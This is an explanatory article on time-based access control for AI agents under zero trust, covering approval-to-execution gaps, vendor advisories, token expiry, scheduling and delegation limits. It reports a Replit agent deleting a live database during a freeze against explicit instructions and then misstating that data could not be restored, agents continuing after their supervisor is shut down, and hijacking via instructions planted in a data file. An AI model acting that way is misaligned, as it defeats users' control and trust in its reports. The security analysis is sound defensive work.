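# Time-based access control for autonomous AI agents in zero-trust systems

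## What zero trust checks, and where time enters the decision

Time-based access control makes permission to use a computer resource depend on when it is used. Familiar examples are a door pass that works only in office hours and a banking session that closes after ten idle minutes. Time-based control is harder with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out actions through tools such as databases, email accounts and deployment systems. An agent can receive permission for an action in the afternoon and carry it out after midnight. By then the person who gave the permission may have withdrawn it, or the facts that justified it may no longer hold.

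Much of the work on this problem starts from zero trust, a security design in which the system checks every request against policy, whatever its network location and even if the user has already logged in. Older company networks relied on a perimeter, and an attacker who got past it could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against perimeter security in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". The usual reference is now *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-207. Its stated aim is to decide each request accurately and grant the fewest privileges the task needs, while treating the network as already compromised.

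Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate what they call an implicit trust zone. Passengers clear one checkpoint and then wait near the gates, where everyone is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. Zero trust is meant to shrink this zone by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. Rose and colleagues describe the zone as a space, but it also has a duration, because a passenger who cleared security at six in the morning still counts as cleared at noon.

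### One tool call, from request to decision

Zero trust involves two separate checks on a request. Authentication establishes who is making it, and authorization determines what the requester may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the two because they fail differently: an agent can prove its identity with a valid token but still lack authority for the particular request it is making.

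Suppose an agent tries to release a new version of an online shop's software. Its language model produces a structured call that names the deployment tool and the version to release. Before the call runs, a policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the deployment service, intercepts it and passes it to the policy decision point. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine decides whether to grant access, based on the organisation's access rules, the identity of the requester, the condition of the machine it runs on, threat reports and activity logs. The policy administrator then issues any credential the session needs and instructs the gateway to allow or block the connection. If the call is approved, the gateway lets it through, monitors the connection and eventually closes it. Rose and colleagues were thinking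 mostly of office laptops and company databases, but their term for a requester covers applications and other non-human entities, so it also covers agents.

This design already takes time into account. The policy engine may consider the date and hour of the request, policy may require a new authorization after a set period, and the administrator may cut a connection after a time-out or once the workflow is complete. But the same document specifies access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently", not necessarily directly before the transaction. Each organisation's policy sets how recent the evaluation must be, balancing recency against availability, usability and cost. An organisation can therefore follow the architecture and still rely on an evaluation that is hours old and may no longer be correct.

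### Four moments in one deployment

In the online shop's release, almost eight hours pass between the check and the execution. At six in the evening, an engineer approves the new version for release that night. This approval is the grant, the recorded decision that gives the agent authority. The check comes ten minutes later, when the agent asks whether it may deploy and the policy decision point finds the approval and permits it. The agent then places the job in a queue. The execution comes at two in the morning, when a worker program takes the job from the queue and sends the command. The effect comes three minutes after that, when the servers switch customers to the new version. This is the first change for anyone outside.

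Suppose the engineer finds a fault at nine in the evening and withdraws the approval. The grant was proper and the check returned a correct answer, but the release at two is unauthorized. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes nearly the same case. The software package, its target and its specification do not change, so a check that looks only for changes in them passes, and the service delivers the package without authority and against its owner's wishes.

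Execution and effect need separate names because, even after a check at two o'clock, the engineer has three minutes in which to withdraw. Security engineers call any such interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The gap ends at what Santos-Grueiro calls the commit boundary, the last point at which the system can withhold the effect.

An agent's authority can also shrink without anyone withdrawing it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved and queued. Before a worker submits the order, new evidence about market conditions lowers the agent's trading limit. Shajari's system gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an authority epoch, so the order carries epoch 41 while the current epoch is 42. A worker that treats queued items as already approved will submit the order anyway,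 but an enforcement point that compares the epochs will reject it. No one edited a policy or cancelled an approval, so a system that monitored only those events could miss the change.

Commercial deployment tools already handle part of this. Microsoft's Azure DevOps service, as described in *Define approvals and checks*, lets an approver defer an approval until a quiet hour in the evening. An owner can also confine deployments to a time window. If the deployment stage has not begun when the window closes, the service automatically withdraws the check's pass and schedules a new evaluation for the next day. Most other decisions, including a person's approval, are final once made. The service also fixes the list of eligible approvers when the checks start, so someone removed from the list after that can still approve. All of these checks control whether a stage starts, so they happen before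 execution and some time before its effect.

### Why agents stretch the interval

When an administrator approves a release and runs it by hand a minute later, there is little time for circumstances to change. Agents lengthen the interval between approval and action in several ways, most obviously through the length of their tasks. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid at one point in a workflow and has since become stale or excessive. They observe that a call that was valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. Queues add waiting time during which no component rechecks the authority, as in Shajari's trading example.

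Delegation passes some authority from a person or agent to another agent. Each agent in a chain of delegation may know only its own part of the job, and news that authority has been withdrawn has further to travel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, describes a supervising agent that launches helpers and is then shut down while the helpers keep running unseen. It recommends a new authorization at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context, and warns against treating the output of an agent further up the chain as proof of permission.

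Agents also take people out of some decisions. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents do, and presents decision-making with limited human supervision as a large part of their appeal. Shajari argues that organisations have long tolerated broad permissions because employees restrain themselves. A night operator who remembers a worried conversation at nine o'clock may telephone someone before pressing the button, whatever the ticket says. Professional duty and fear for one's reputation therefore act as partial access controls, and software has no ready equivalent for either. The argument rests on how institutions work rather than on measurements, but it explains why a loose permission that was harmless when a person held it may need tighter limits when an agent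 does.

### At what time should the system ask?

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) defines a function auth(*s*, *r*, *t*) that returns "allow" or "deny" according to whether subject *s* may access resource *r* at time *t*. A workflow that runs from *t*₀ to *t*ₙ has many possible values of *t*, and the designer has to choose which of them to use in the access decision.

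Tallam illustrates agent workflows with a company takeover, in which an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities, one agent retrieves documents and another combines them. Suppose the analyst loses access to some of the documents halfway through. Under initiation-time evaluation, the system checks authority once, when the workflow starts, and assumes it lasts. This is simple, but the agents keep reading documents that the analyst is no longer allowed to see. Under access-time evaluation, the system checks at every retrieval. The next read of a restricted document fails, as it should, but the work stops in the middle, and someone must undo part of it or deliver a summary clearly marked as incomplete. Under completion-time evaluation, the system checks just before delivery. This keeps restricted material from the analyst, but the agents have already read all the documents and may have used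 a lot of computation on a summary that no one can use.

Tallam calls the choice a governance decision and asks that systems support all three policies, with the trade-offs written down. Elsewhere in the paper, Tallam requires authorization at every retrieval and rejects a single check at the start. These requirements are hard to reconcile, and Tallam clearly prefers access-time checks.

The scheme is also designed for data retrieval, and it works differently when the agent acts on the world. A check before delivery can keep a summary from the analyst, but it comes too late for the online shop, because customers are already using the new version when the agent reports its result. Checking at each access works better, but how well it works depends on how close the check is to the effect.

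Tallam describes a fault on a production platform where a gateway was supposed to tie each user's session to one workspace. When that step failed, the gateway silently fell back to a general login, and the user's later requests reached resources outside the workspace. No attacker was involved, and the engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail whenever that step failed. Tallam classes this as a failure of temporal validity, although a broken session caused it rather than the passage of time. The evidence comes from one platform, and Tallam gives no count of how often such faults occur.

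### Time as a security boundary

A security boundary, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that some component outside the agent enforces, so that the rule holds even if the agent is mistaken or an attacker has taken control of it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to release the software only if the approval still stands does not qualify. The agent may misread the instruction, or text hidden in a document may override it. Surapani and colleagues grant that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but they treat this as a first filter, since it gives a probability of compliance where a boundary needs a definite refusal. Microsoft's deployment checks meet the definition in one important respect: they sit outside the file that describes the deployment, so a person or program that can edit the file cannot alter them. (An administrator of the protected resource can still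 bypass some of them, and the service shows who did.)

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to want such boundaries around agents that have passed every identity check. An attacker can hijack an authorized agent on a scientific supercomputer by planting instructions in a data file. The agent follows them using a real user's credentials and permissions, so authentication and authorization both succeed. An enforced time limit would stop the agent from acting after its window closed, but it would not restrict what the agent did before then.

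In *When Time Becomes a Security Boundary in AI Systems*, a December 2025 blog post excerpted from a forthcoming book on zero trust for multi-agent systems, Black argues that time itself should be a security boundary. Black argues that identity checks and authorization do not establish whether an action is still justified at the present moment, and that a family of attacks, from replayed messages to instructions planted for later, exploits the gap between when a permission is issued and when it is used. "Time is not just metadata," Black writes. "It is part of the trust decision itself." The post reports no experiment or incident, and it offers no survey of systems to support its claim that most never check when an action should be allowed.

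The question is older than AI agents. Work on temporal role-based access control attached schedules to job roles, and in 2004 Park and Sandhu proposed a more general theory in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*. Classic access control, as they described it, checks a right before access begins, then lets access continue for some time without further checks. In usage control, permission must continue to hold during use. Their model allows decisions before use, during use or both, based on attributes of the user and the object, obligations the user must fulfil, and environmental conditions such as the local time or whether the system is under attack. A system that keeps checking for revocation during use can cut off access at once, but Park and Sandhu noted that designers rarely built such systems.

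Park and Sandhu also let attributes change as a result of use, so that a right to play a song five times a day shrinks with each play. They cited 1997 work by Thomas and Sandhu for the earlier idea of rights that are created just in time for a task and used up by it. Much of the present debate about agents therefore revisits known ideas under harder conditions. Park and Sandhu left delegation for later work, along with the practical problem of getting up-to-date attribute values from a trusted source. Agents depend heavily on both. Their typical case was also a use that lasts, such as listening to music, which a system can interrupt. A payment or a release to customers may be over before an ongoing check can interrupt it.

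Current proposals differ over what should end an agent's authority. One view, in line with Black's call for automatic expiry, has every permission lapse at a set time. Santos-Grueiro wants a fresh check when a change takes effect, so that the service applies it only while a complete and current justification covers that exact change. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, would make the agent seek authority again after a fixed number of operations rather than seconds. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a study of coding agents, ties authority to the work, so that an agent gains access to a file when part of the task needs it and loses access when that part is done.

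## How permissions outlive the reasons for them

All four proposals address the problem of authority that stays usable after the reason for it has gone. This can happen in at least four ways, and each opens a gap at a different point between the grant and the effect.

A permission can outlive its reason when circumstances change after approval. Santos-Grueiro lists a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, an agent product that runs commands on its user's machines. A user approved a command that ran a script file. If someone rewrote the file between the approval and the execution, the command's text stayed the same, and OpenClaw ran the new contents under the old approval.

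An instruction can also run after its author has lost access. Suppose an analyst sets an agent to email a customer report every Friday, then moves to another department on a Wednesday and loses her authority to send it. A system that checked her authority only when she set up the schedule will still send the report that Friday. Another OpenClaw flaw is similar. An operator tightened the policy while an action waited in a queue, and the receiving machine still carried out the action. The repaired version checks the policy when OpenClaw's gateway delivers the queued action. Because the machine executes the action later, the repair shortens the period in which a policy change can be missed but doesn't eliminate it.

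Replay is the repetition of a request that was legitimate once. Suppose an accounts agent has permission to pay an invoice and sends the request, but a network failure blocks the reply. If the agent sends the request again, or an attacker who copied it does, the supplier is paid twice under a permission that was granted and checked once. The second request may come only seconds after the first, so an expiry time measured in minutes would not prevent it. The usual remedy is a nonce, an identifier that the service accepts only once. Santos-Grueiro also cites a related flaw from 2024 in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. Jenkins could rebuild an earlier run after someone had revoked the approval of its script. A nonce would not have helped, because rebuilds are meant to be repeatable, so the remedy was to check the approval again.

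Long-lived credentials can open the widest gap between granting access and later checking it. For example, a company creates a token in January so that an agent can move some customer records. The job takes a week, but the token is still in a configuration file in August, and anyone who finds it can use it. The service may check the token on every request, milliseconds before it acts, but it checks only whether the token is valid, not whether the agent still needs access.

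### Seventeen repaired flaws in agent products

The two OpenClaw flaws come from a set of 17 security advisories, which are vendor notices describing a flaw and the version that fixes it. Santos-Grueiro collected them from OpenClaw and two coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code, and set the selection rules before reading them. Each advisory, or its entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, had to name a fixed version and a permission (an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy) and describe a lasting effect outside that permission's scope. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and effects that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro left out four more advisories as open to dispute.

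Some clear timing flaws fall under these exclusions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one in Claude Code. Versions earlier than 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it.

In five of the 17 advisories, something changed after the approval and the approval survived the change.

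| Product | What the approval covered | What changed before execution | What the repaired version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A configuration entry for an outside tool server | Someone edited the command in the entry | Requires a new approval when the entry changes |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | Someone rewrote the script | Compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval |
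| OpenClaw | A command identified by a program's name | The search path changed, so the name led to a different program | Checks that the name still leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | A link in place of the folder now pointed elsewhere | Rejects a working folder that is a link |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | An operator tightened the policy | Checks the policy when the gateway delivers the action |

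Vendors filed four of these five under CWE-367, the standard catalogue number for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. They filed none of the other twelve there, because nothing had changed after approval; the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor's installation dialog showed users a command but hid its arguments, which determine what the command does. OpenClaw accepted approval for a run on one machine as approval for a run on another. In Claude Code, a user could approve one exact version of a plugin and get the newest code from a branch with the same name.

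Better timing alone would not have fixed any of the twelve, because the products needed to compare the action with the permission. If OpenClaw had rechecked the approval a millisecond before running the command on the wrong machine, the check would have passed, since the approval had neither expired nor been withdrawn. A five-minute expiry would still have allowed the mistake within that window. Six of the twelve repairs make the product record or display more of what the user is approving. The other six check that what is about to run matches what the user approved. Timing still matters, since most of the 17 repairs do their checking at execution.

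These figures do not show that mismatched approvals are more than twice as common as outdated ones. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and a product may have many advisories because it has many flaws or because many people are looking for them. Advisories also cover only flaws that someone noticed and reported. An agent that exceeds its approval often finishes the task without an error, which gives the user little reason to investigate. Advisories also do not count approvals that worked as intended, so Santos-Grueiro does not estimate a general failure rate. Selecting the advisories also involved some judgement. A language-model agent that applied the same rules to 21 candidates reached the same decision on 18 of them.

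### Approvals that an agent keeps

Coding agents commonly ask the user before running a command. Some also let the user approve later requests in advance. OpenClaw, for example, offers an "Allow Always" choice, which it stores and applies without asking again.

At least four of the twelve mismatches involved stored approvals of this kind in OpenClaw. An Allow Always decision for one exact command also let the same program run with different arguments. Approval of a command that launches an inner command also let it launch a different inner command. A reusable approval for a command in one folder worked in another folder, and a standing approval for a file transfer on one machine worked on another machine. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw with inner commands and version 2026.8.1 fixed the other three, each by tying the stored approval to the missing detail. As Santos-Grueiro describes them,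 none of these fixes adds an end date, so a permission granted on Monday for a job that ends on Tuesday is now narrower but lasts as long as before.

Cursor's fix instead ends a stored approval when the configuration entry is edited, which triggers a new request for approval. The old approval could last an hour or a year, depending on when the entry changes.

Software frameworks for building agents also store approvals, if only until the tool runs. LangChain's human-review component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position, and OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, executes every waiting action once the user confirms. Santos-Grueiro found that neither rereads the approval policy or the outside facts when the tool runs. LangGraph, a related framework, keeps an approval with no expiry or withdrawal, so it can remain in force as long as the workflow is paused.

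Other products recheck one fact. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to one call and a fingerprint of its arguments, and looks the decision up when the call runs. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks again where a file path leads when the agent opens the file. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not specify what a one-time approval covers. Santos-Grueiro's comparison therefore gives a fairly good picture of what approvals are tied to, but much less information about how long coding agents keep them.

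### Wider access without an attacker

Tallam describes a second fault at the same point in the production platform whose gateway silently fell back to a general login. The service that admitted users to a workspace returned the standard success code even when it had failed to tie the session to that workspace. Users kept working, believing the workspace was isolated, and the audit record showed a delegation of authority that had never taken place. The engineers fixed this by refusing entry whenever the session was not tied to the workspace.

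Tallam traces both faults to two reasonable engineering habits: keeping a service running when part of it fails, and reporting success optimistically. No attacker caused either fault. Both habits can make ordinary software more pleasant to use, but in an access check they can widen someone's authority without anyone noticing. Checking more often would have helped only if the checks tested the session itself, because a check that relied on the audit record would have confirmed the false delegation.

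In Tallam's third case, add-on programs could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software images they ran from. All three cases left a user or program with more authority than anyone intended. They show that competent engineers can cause such failures in ordinary work, though Tallam acknowledges that three cases from a single system do not prove the paper's general model.

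### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during what Lemkin described as a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

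The freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the agent, with nothing to enforce it. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). He added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. Until then, Replit's apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to the company's announcement of the change, which the aggregator PulseAugur carries in part.

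The agent could therefore still access the live data throughout the freeze. Lemkin had withdrawn permission in conversation, but no policy enforcement point applied his decision to the agent's commands, so the existing grant still let the agent execute what he had forbidden.

Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and from messages the agent wrote when he questioned it. The agent attributed the deletion to panic, but its messages are poor evidence of why it acted. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Masad's reply is firmer evidence, because it confirms both the deletion and the lack of separation between the databases. But one widely publicised case does not show how often agents break such instructions.

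Masad also promised a planning-only mode, which Replit (2025) introduced that September as "plan mode". There, users can discuss and list future tasks before switching to a build mode that carries out the work. Separate databases are the stronger remedy for this failure because an agent with no access to live data cannot delete it, even if it ignores an instruction.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

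Salesloft, a sales-software company, supplies Drift, an AI chat agent that other companies put on their websites. Many of them connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets someone authorize one service to use an account at another without sharing a password. OAuth can issue an access token, which opens the account, and a refresh token, which obtains a new access token when the old one expires. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens of both kinds (The Hacker News, 2025), so short-lived access tokens alone would have given limited protection.

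*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the attackers' activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. The stolen tokens therefore worked for at least twelve days after their first known use. Tokens connecting Drift to Google email accounts apparently lasted longer. An attacker used them on 9 August, and Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked them.

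The attackers may have had the tokens for longer than that. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company's investigation found that intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how they did this or why the tokens were stored there.

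Cloudflare (2025), an internet company and one of the victims, found that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. After exploring the account, the attacker stayed away for nearly 48 hours and returned on 16 August, when the stolen credential still worked. The next day the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The cases contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens, which customers or staff had included in support messages. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all. It did not learn of the theft until 23 August, three days after Salesloft had cut the connection.

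Drift's customers still wanted it to have access, so a fresh check of their approval would have passed even though attackers now held the tokens. Cloudflare's advice to restrict such connections to known network addresses deals with that problem directly. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, but this figure measures the reach of a single theft, not how often attackers steal agents' tokens.

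Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. The attacker had access for about four and a half days before the final export. A weekly replacement at a random point in the week would have had about a two-in-three chance of interrupting that access, provided the attacker could not also steal the new secret.

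## The case for giving every permission an expiry time

Replacing secrets every week limits how long a stolen one works, but someone has to keep the replacement system running. An issuer can instead write an expiry time into a credential when creating it, and services will refuse the credential after that time. Black argues that every permission an agent holds should expire this way unless someone renews it.

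Revocation, the alternative to expiry, requires an organisation that withdraws a permission early to notify every service that might still accept it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* points out that if the issuer waits for every agent to confirm, one offline agent can stall the withdrawal or leave access open. Many services also verify tokens by checking the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance for research services, treats such tokens as impossible to revoke in practice. A revocation standard exists, but a service that checks only the signature does not detect that the issuer has revoked the token.

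A service can enforce an expiry time without receiving a message. It compares the credential's end time with a clock, so it can refuse an old credential even if the issuer has crashed or an attacker is blocking revocation notices. An issuer failure therefore reduces availability rather than security. If the issuer is down for two hours, agents with one-hour tokens stop working, and none of them keeps access after its token expires.

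Expiry also removes permissions that everyone has forgotten. With a seven-day expiry, the January token for moving customer records would have lapsed before August, because nobody had a reason to renew it.

### Official advice on agents' credentials

Government guidance favours short-lived credentials for agents but gives few numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend short-lived credentials and a verified identity for each agent. The agencies do not treat expiry as a substitute for checking, and they criticise systems that evaluate permissions only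 once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated decision to allow access.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, notes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. Developers often give an agent a long-lived key because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working, and these keys end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

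NIST has not set a lifetime for agents' credentials. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public whether an agent's identifying data should last only for a task or stay fixed. As of November 2026, NIST's NCCoE had published a summary of the replies and was still taking comments.

The nearest thing to an official time limit is in a draft about tokens in general, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), which recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour, and less where the risk is higher. Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote it for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and asked reviewers whether the figure was right. AARC also suggests one hour by default for tokens that services verify offline, with a minimum of 15 minutes, because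 an hour is typically long enough to reach a protected service and use it, for example by going through a login. That is reasonable for a person at a keyboard, but it is little help in estimating how long an agent needs.

Standards bodies have focused on making short lifetimes workable. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that a long task may outlast its first token and calls for renewal methods that still keep privileges small. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is developing Transaction Tokens, short-lived tokens that carry authorization through a chain of calls. NIST lists these among the specifications that could help narrow authority as one agent delegates to another.

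### The times in a signed token

Many of these proposals use the token format that *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defined for the IETF. The issuer normally signs the token's named fields, so an agent that changes its own expiry time invalidates the signature. The four relevant fields are below, with times for a token that lets an agent release the online shop's new version at two in the morning.

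| Field | Meaning | Value for the release |
|---|---|---|
| `iat` (issued at) | When the issuer created the token | 01:55 |
| `nbf` (not before) | The earliest time at which a service may accept it | 02:00 |
| `exp` (expiration) | The time from which a service must refuse it | 02:10 |
| `jti` (token identifier) | A value unique to this token | A random string |

The token stores each time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so it doesn't depend on anyone's time zone. If *t* is the current time on the service's clock and *ε* is its allowance for clock error, the service accepts the token only when

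nbf − *ε* ≤ *t* < exp + *ε*

The allowance exists because the issuer's and the service's clocks rarely agree exactly. Jones and colleagues permit a small one, usually no more than a few minutes. *jwt-compact 0.8.0*, a token library for the programming language Rust, uses 60 seconds by default. With 60 seconds at each end, the service would accept the release token from 01:59 until just before 02:11, which is twelve minutes instead of ten. The same allowance would extend a 30-second token to two and a half minutes, so very short lifetimes achieve little unless the clocks agree closely.

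A service can also limit a token's age by requiring that *t* − iat be no greater than some maximum. This limit protects the service from an issuer that sets distant expiry dates. The standard provides `iat` for calculating a token's age but gives no rule for refusing a token because of its age. *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a request to clarify the related OpenID Connect standard, reports that software libraries differ in whether they allow for clock error when they check the issue time. One service may therefore accept a token whose issue time appears to be a few seconds in the future, while another refuses it.

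All four fields are optional. A token without `exp` is still correctly formed, so a policy enforcement point that checks the expiry time only when the field is present will accept the token indefinitely. Galluzzo and Regenscheid prevent this by requiring an issue time, a validity window and a unique identifier in every token.

They also recommend limiting how long issuers use the same key to sign tokens, because anyone who steals a signing key can create tokens with any expiry time. They suggest a maximum of 30 days for a key that a cloud provider uses across several customers, three months for a key specific to one customer, and a year for a key used by a system on an organisation's own premises.

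### Renewal and replay

Short-lived tokens suit long tasks only if the agent can get new ones, usually with a refresh token. At each renewal, the issuer can check the agent's current authority and refuse to issue another token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that this lets a provider cut off access without the overhead of making every access token revocable.

Suppose the online shop's agent received a one-hour token at 18:10 and renewed it every hour. The engineer withdrew the approval at 21:00, so the issuer would refuse the 21:10 renewal and the agent would have no valid token for the 02:00 release. If the engineer had instead withdrawn the approval at 01:50, the agent's token would have stayed valid until 02:10, and the release would have gone ahead. If withdrawals are spread evenly over the hour, the old permission lasts another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most, plus the allowance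 for clock error.

This works only if the issuer checks the underlying approval at each renewal. An issuer that checks only whether the refresh token is genuine will extend the permission for as long as the agent keeps requesting renewal. The refresh token also needs its own expiry time, because it is a long-lived credential, and attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens from Drift. For programs rather than people, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend combining refresh tokens with registered devices and systems that detect stolen credentials. They also recommend that, where possible, the agent prove it holds a secret key tied to the token. For higher-assurance work, they allow organisations to omit refresh tokens and require a new login.

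Renewal does not prevent replay while a permission is still valid. If a second copy of the accounts agent's payment request arrives during that time, a service that checks only the signature and the time will pay again, because both are valid.

The service can prevent replay by treating each token's `jti` as a nonce. It has to look up the identifier and record it in one atomic step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together at different servers could both pass before either server recorded the identifier. If one token covers several calls, each call needs its own nonce, because the token's `jti` stays the same.

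Expiry limits the size of the record of used tokens. Once a token has expired, the time check rejects any copy, so the service can delete its identifier. A service that receives 100 single-use tokens a second, each acceptable for twelve minutes, must store at most 72,000 identifiers. If the tokens never expired, it would have to keep every identifier forever.

### Windows that open every night

Some permissions should apply only at certain hours, such as permission to run a stock-correction job between 01:00 and 02:00 each night. A single expiry time cannot express this schedule. In role-based access control, people or programs receive permissions through a role, such as "night nurse". *TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) describes a temporal version, which adds a calendar pattern with an overall start and end date. The system switches the role on and off accordingly.

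One role can also trigger another, immediately or after a delay. In a hospital, for example, the system enables the nurses' night role when it enables the doctors'. Administrators give rules priorities to resolve conflicts, and if two conflicting rules have equal priority, the one that disables the role takes precedence.

Joshi, Bertino and colleagues extended the model in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (2005). They separated the period when a role is available from the time when someone is using it, and allowed limits on both. An organisation could make the stock-correction role available between 01:00 and 02:00 but let the agent use it for only 20 minutes in total. The generalized model also puts time limits on role membership and on the permissions a role carries. A contractor's agent could lose the role on 31 December while the role continued to exist.

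These models can work with signed tokens. The policy decision point keeps the schedule and issues a separate token for each night, so a token stolen one night won't work the next. But it must first convert the schedule's local hours to UTC, which can go wrong when the clocks change.

On 1 November 2026, the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 occurred twice in most of the United States because the clocks went back. In New York, it ran from 05:00 to 06:00 UTC on daylight time, then again from 06:00 to 07:00 UTC on standard time. A service that compared schedules with local clock time would have left a permission scheduled for that hour open for two hours, and a job set for 01:15 could have run twice.

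Converting the window to UTC does not automatically solve the problem. A program that converts each end separately may use the first 01:00, which was 05:00 UTC. But 02:00 occurred only once that night, at 07:00 UTC, because the clocks went back to 01:00 just as they would first have reached it. The resulting token would last two hours, although the policy allows one. It is safer to choose one occurrence of the hour and add exactly 3,600 seconds to its start. For the first occurrence, `nbf` is 1793509200 and `exp` is 1793512800. The policy has to state which occurrence it means, because "01:00 to 02:00" could mean either.

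The opposite problem arises in spring. On 14 March 2027, clocks in most of the country are due to jump from 02:00 to 03:00, so a permission valid only between those times would not take effect that day.

### Passing a deadline from agent to agent

When one agent delegates to another, the new credential should not outlast the one it came from. If an agent delegates at time *t* and asks for a lifetime *L*, the rule is

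exp(child) = min(*t* + *L*, exp(parent))

A delegated permission should not start before the permission it comes from. Suppose a coordinating agent receives an hour of access to customer records at 14:00. It delegates part of the work to a research agent, which later delegates to a mailing agent.

| Agent | Receives credential | Lifetime requested | Parent's expiry | Its own expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
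| Coordinator | 14:00 | 60 minutes | None | 15:00 |
| Researcher | 14:10 | 30 minutes | 15:00 | 14:40 |
| Mailer | 14:30 | 30 minutes | 14:40 | 14:40 |

When one agent delegates a task to another, the new credential should expire no later than the delegating agent's own. Suppose a coordinator has a one-hour credential that expires at 14:40, and it delegates work to a second agent, which delegates to a mailer. If the mailer asks for 30 minutes of access when only ten remain, it gets ten. If someone shuts down the coordinator at 14:20, the other two agents may keep running unnoticed, but their access ends at 14:40. Without this rule, each agent could obtain a new one-hour credential for the next just before its own expired, and three agents could extend one hour of permission to almost three.

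Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can split into branches that later merge. If an action depends on authority from two branches, the natural extension of the rule is to use the earlier expiry time.

An agent cannot shorten the lifetime of an ordinary signed token, because any change breaks the signature, so it has to ask the issuer for a shorter-lived one. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues removed the need for that request in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a credential that lets any holder add conditions, called caveats, but no one can remove them.

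The service that will check the macaroon starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Each new caveat uses the previous code as its key:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "time < 15:00")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time < 14:40")

The coordinator holds *s*₁. To delegate, it adds the 14:40 caveat and gives the researcher the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. The researcher cannot compute *s*₁ from *s*₂, so it cannot remove the 14:40 limit. When the researcher presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the codes from *k* and checks by its own clock that every caveat holds. Adding "time < 18:00" would not extend the researcher's access, because the 14:40 limit still applies.

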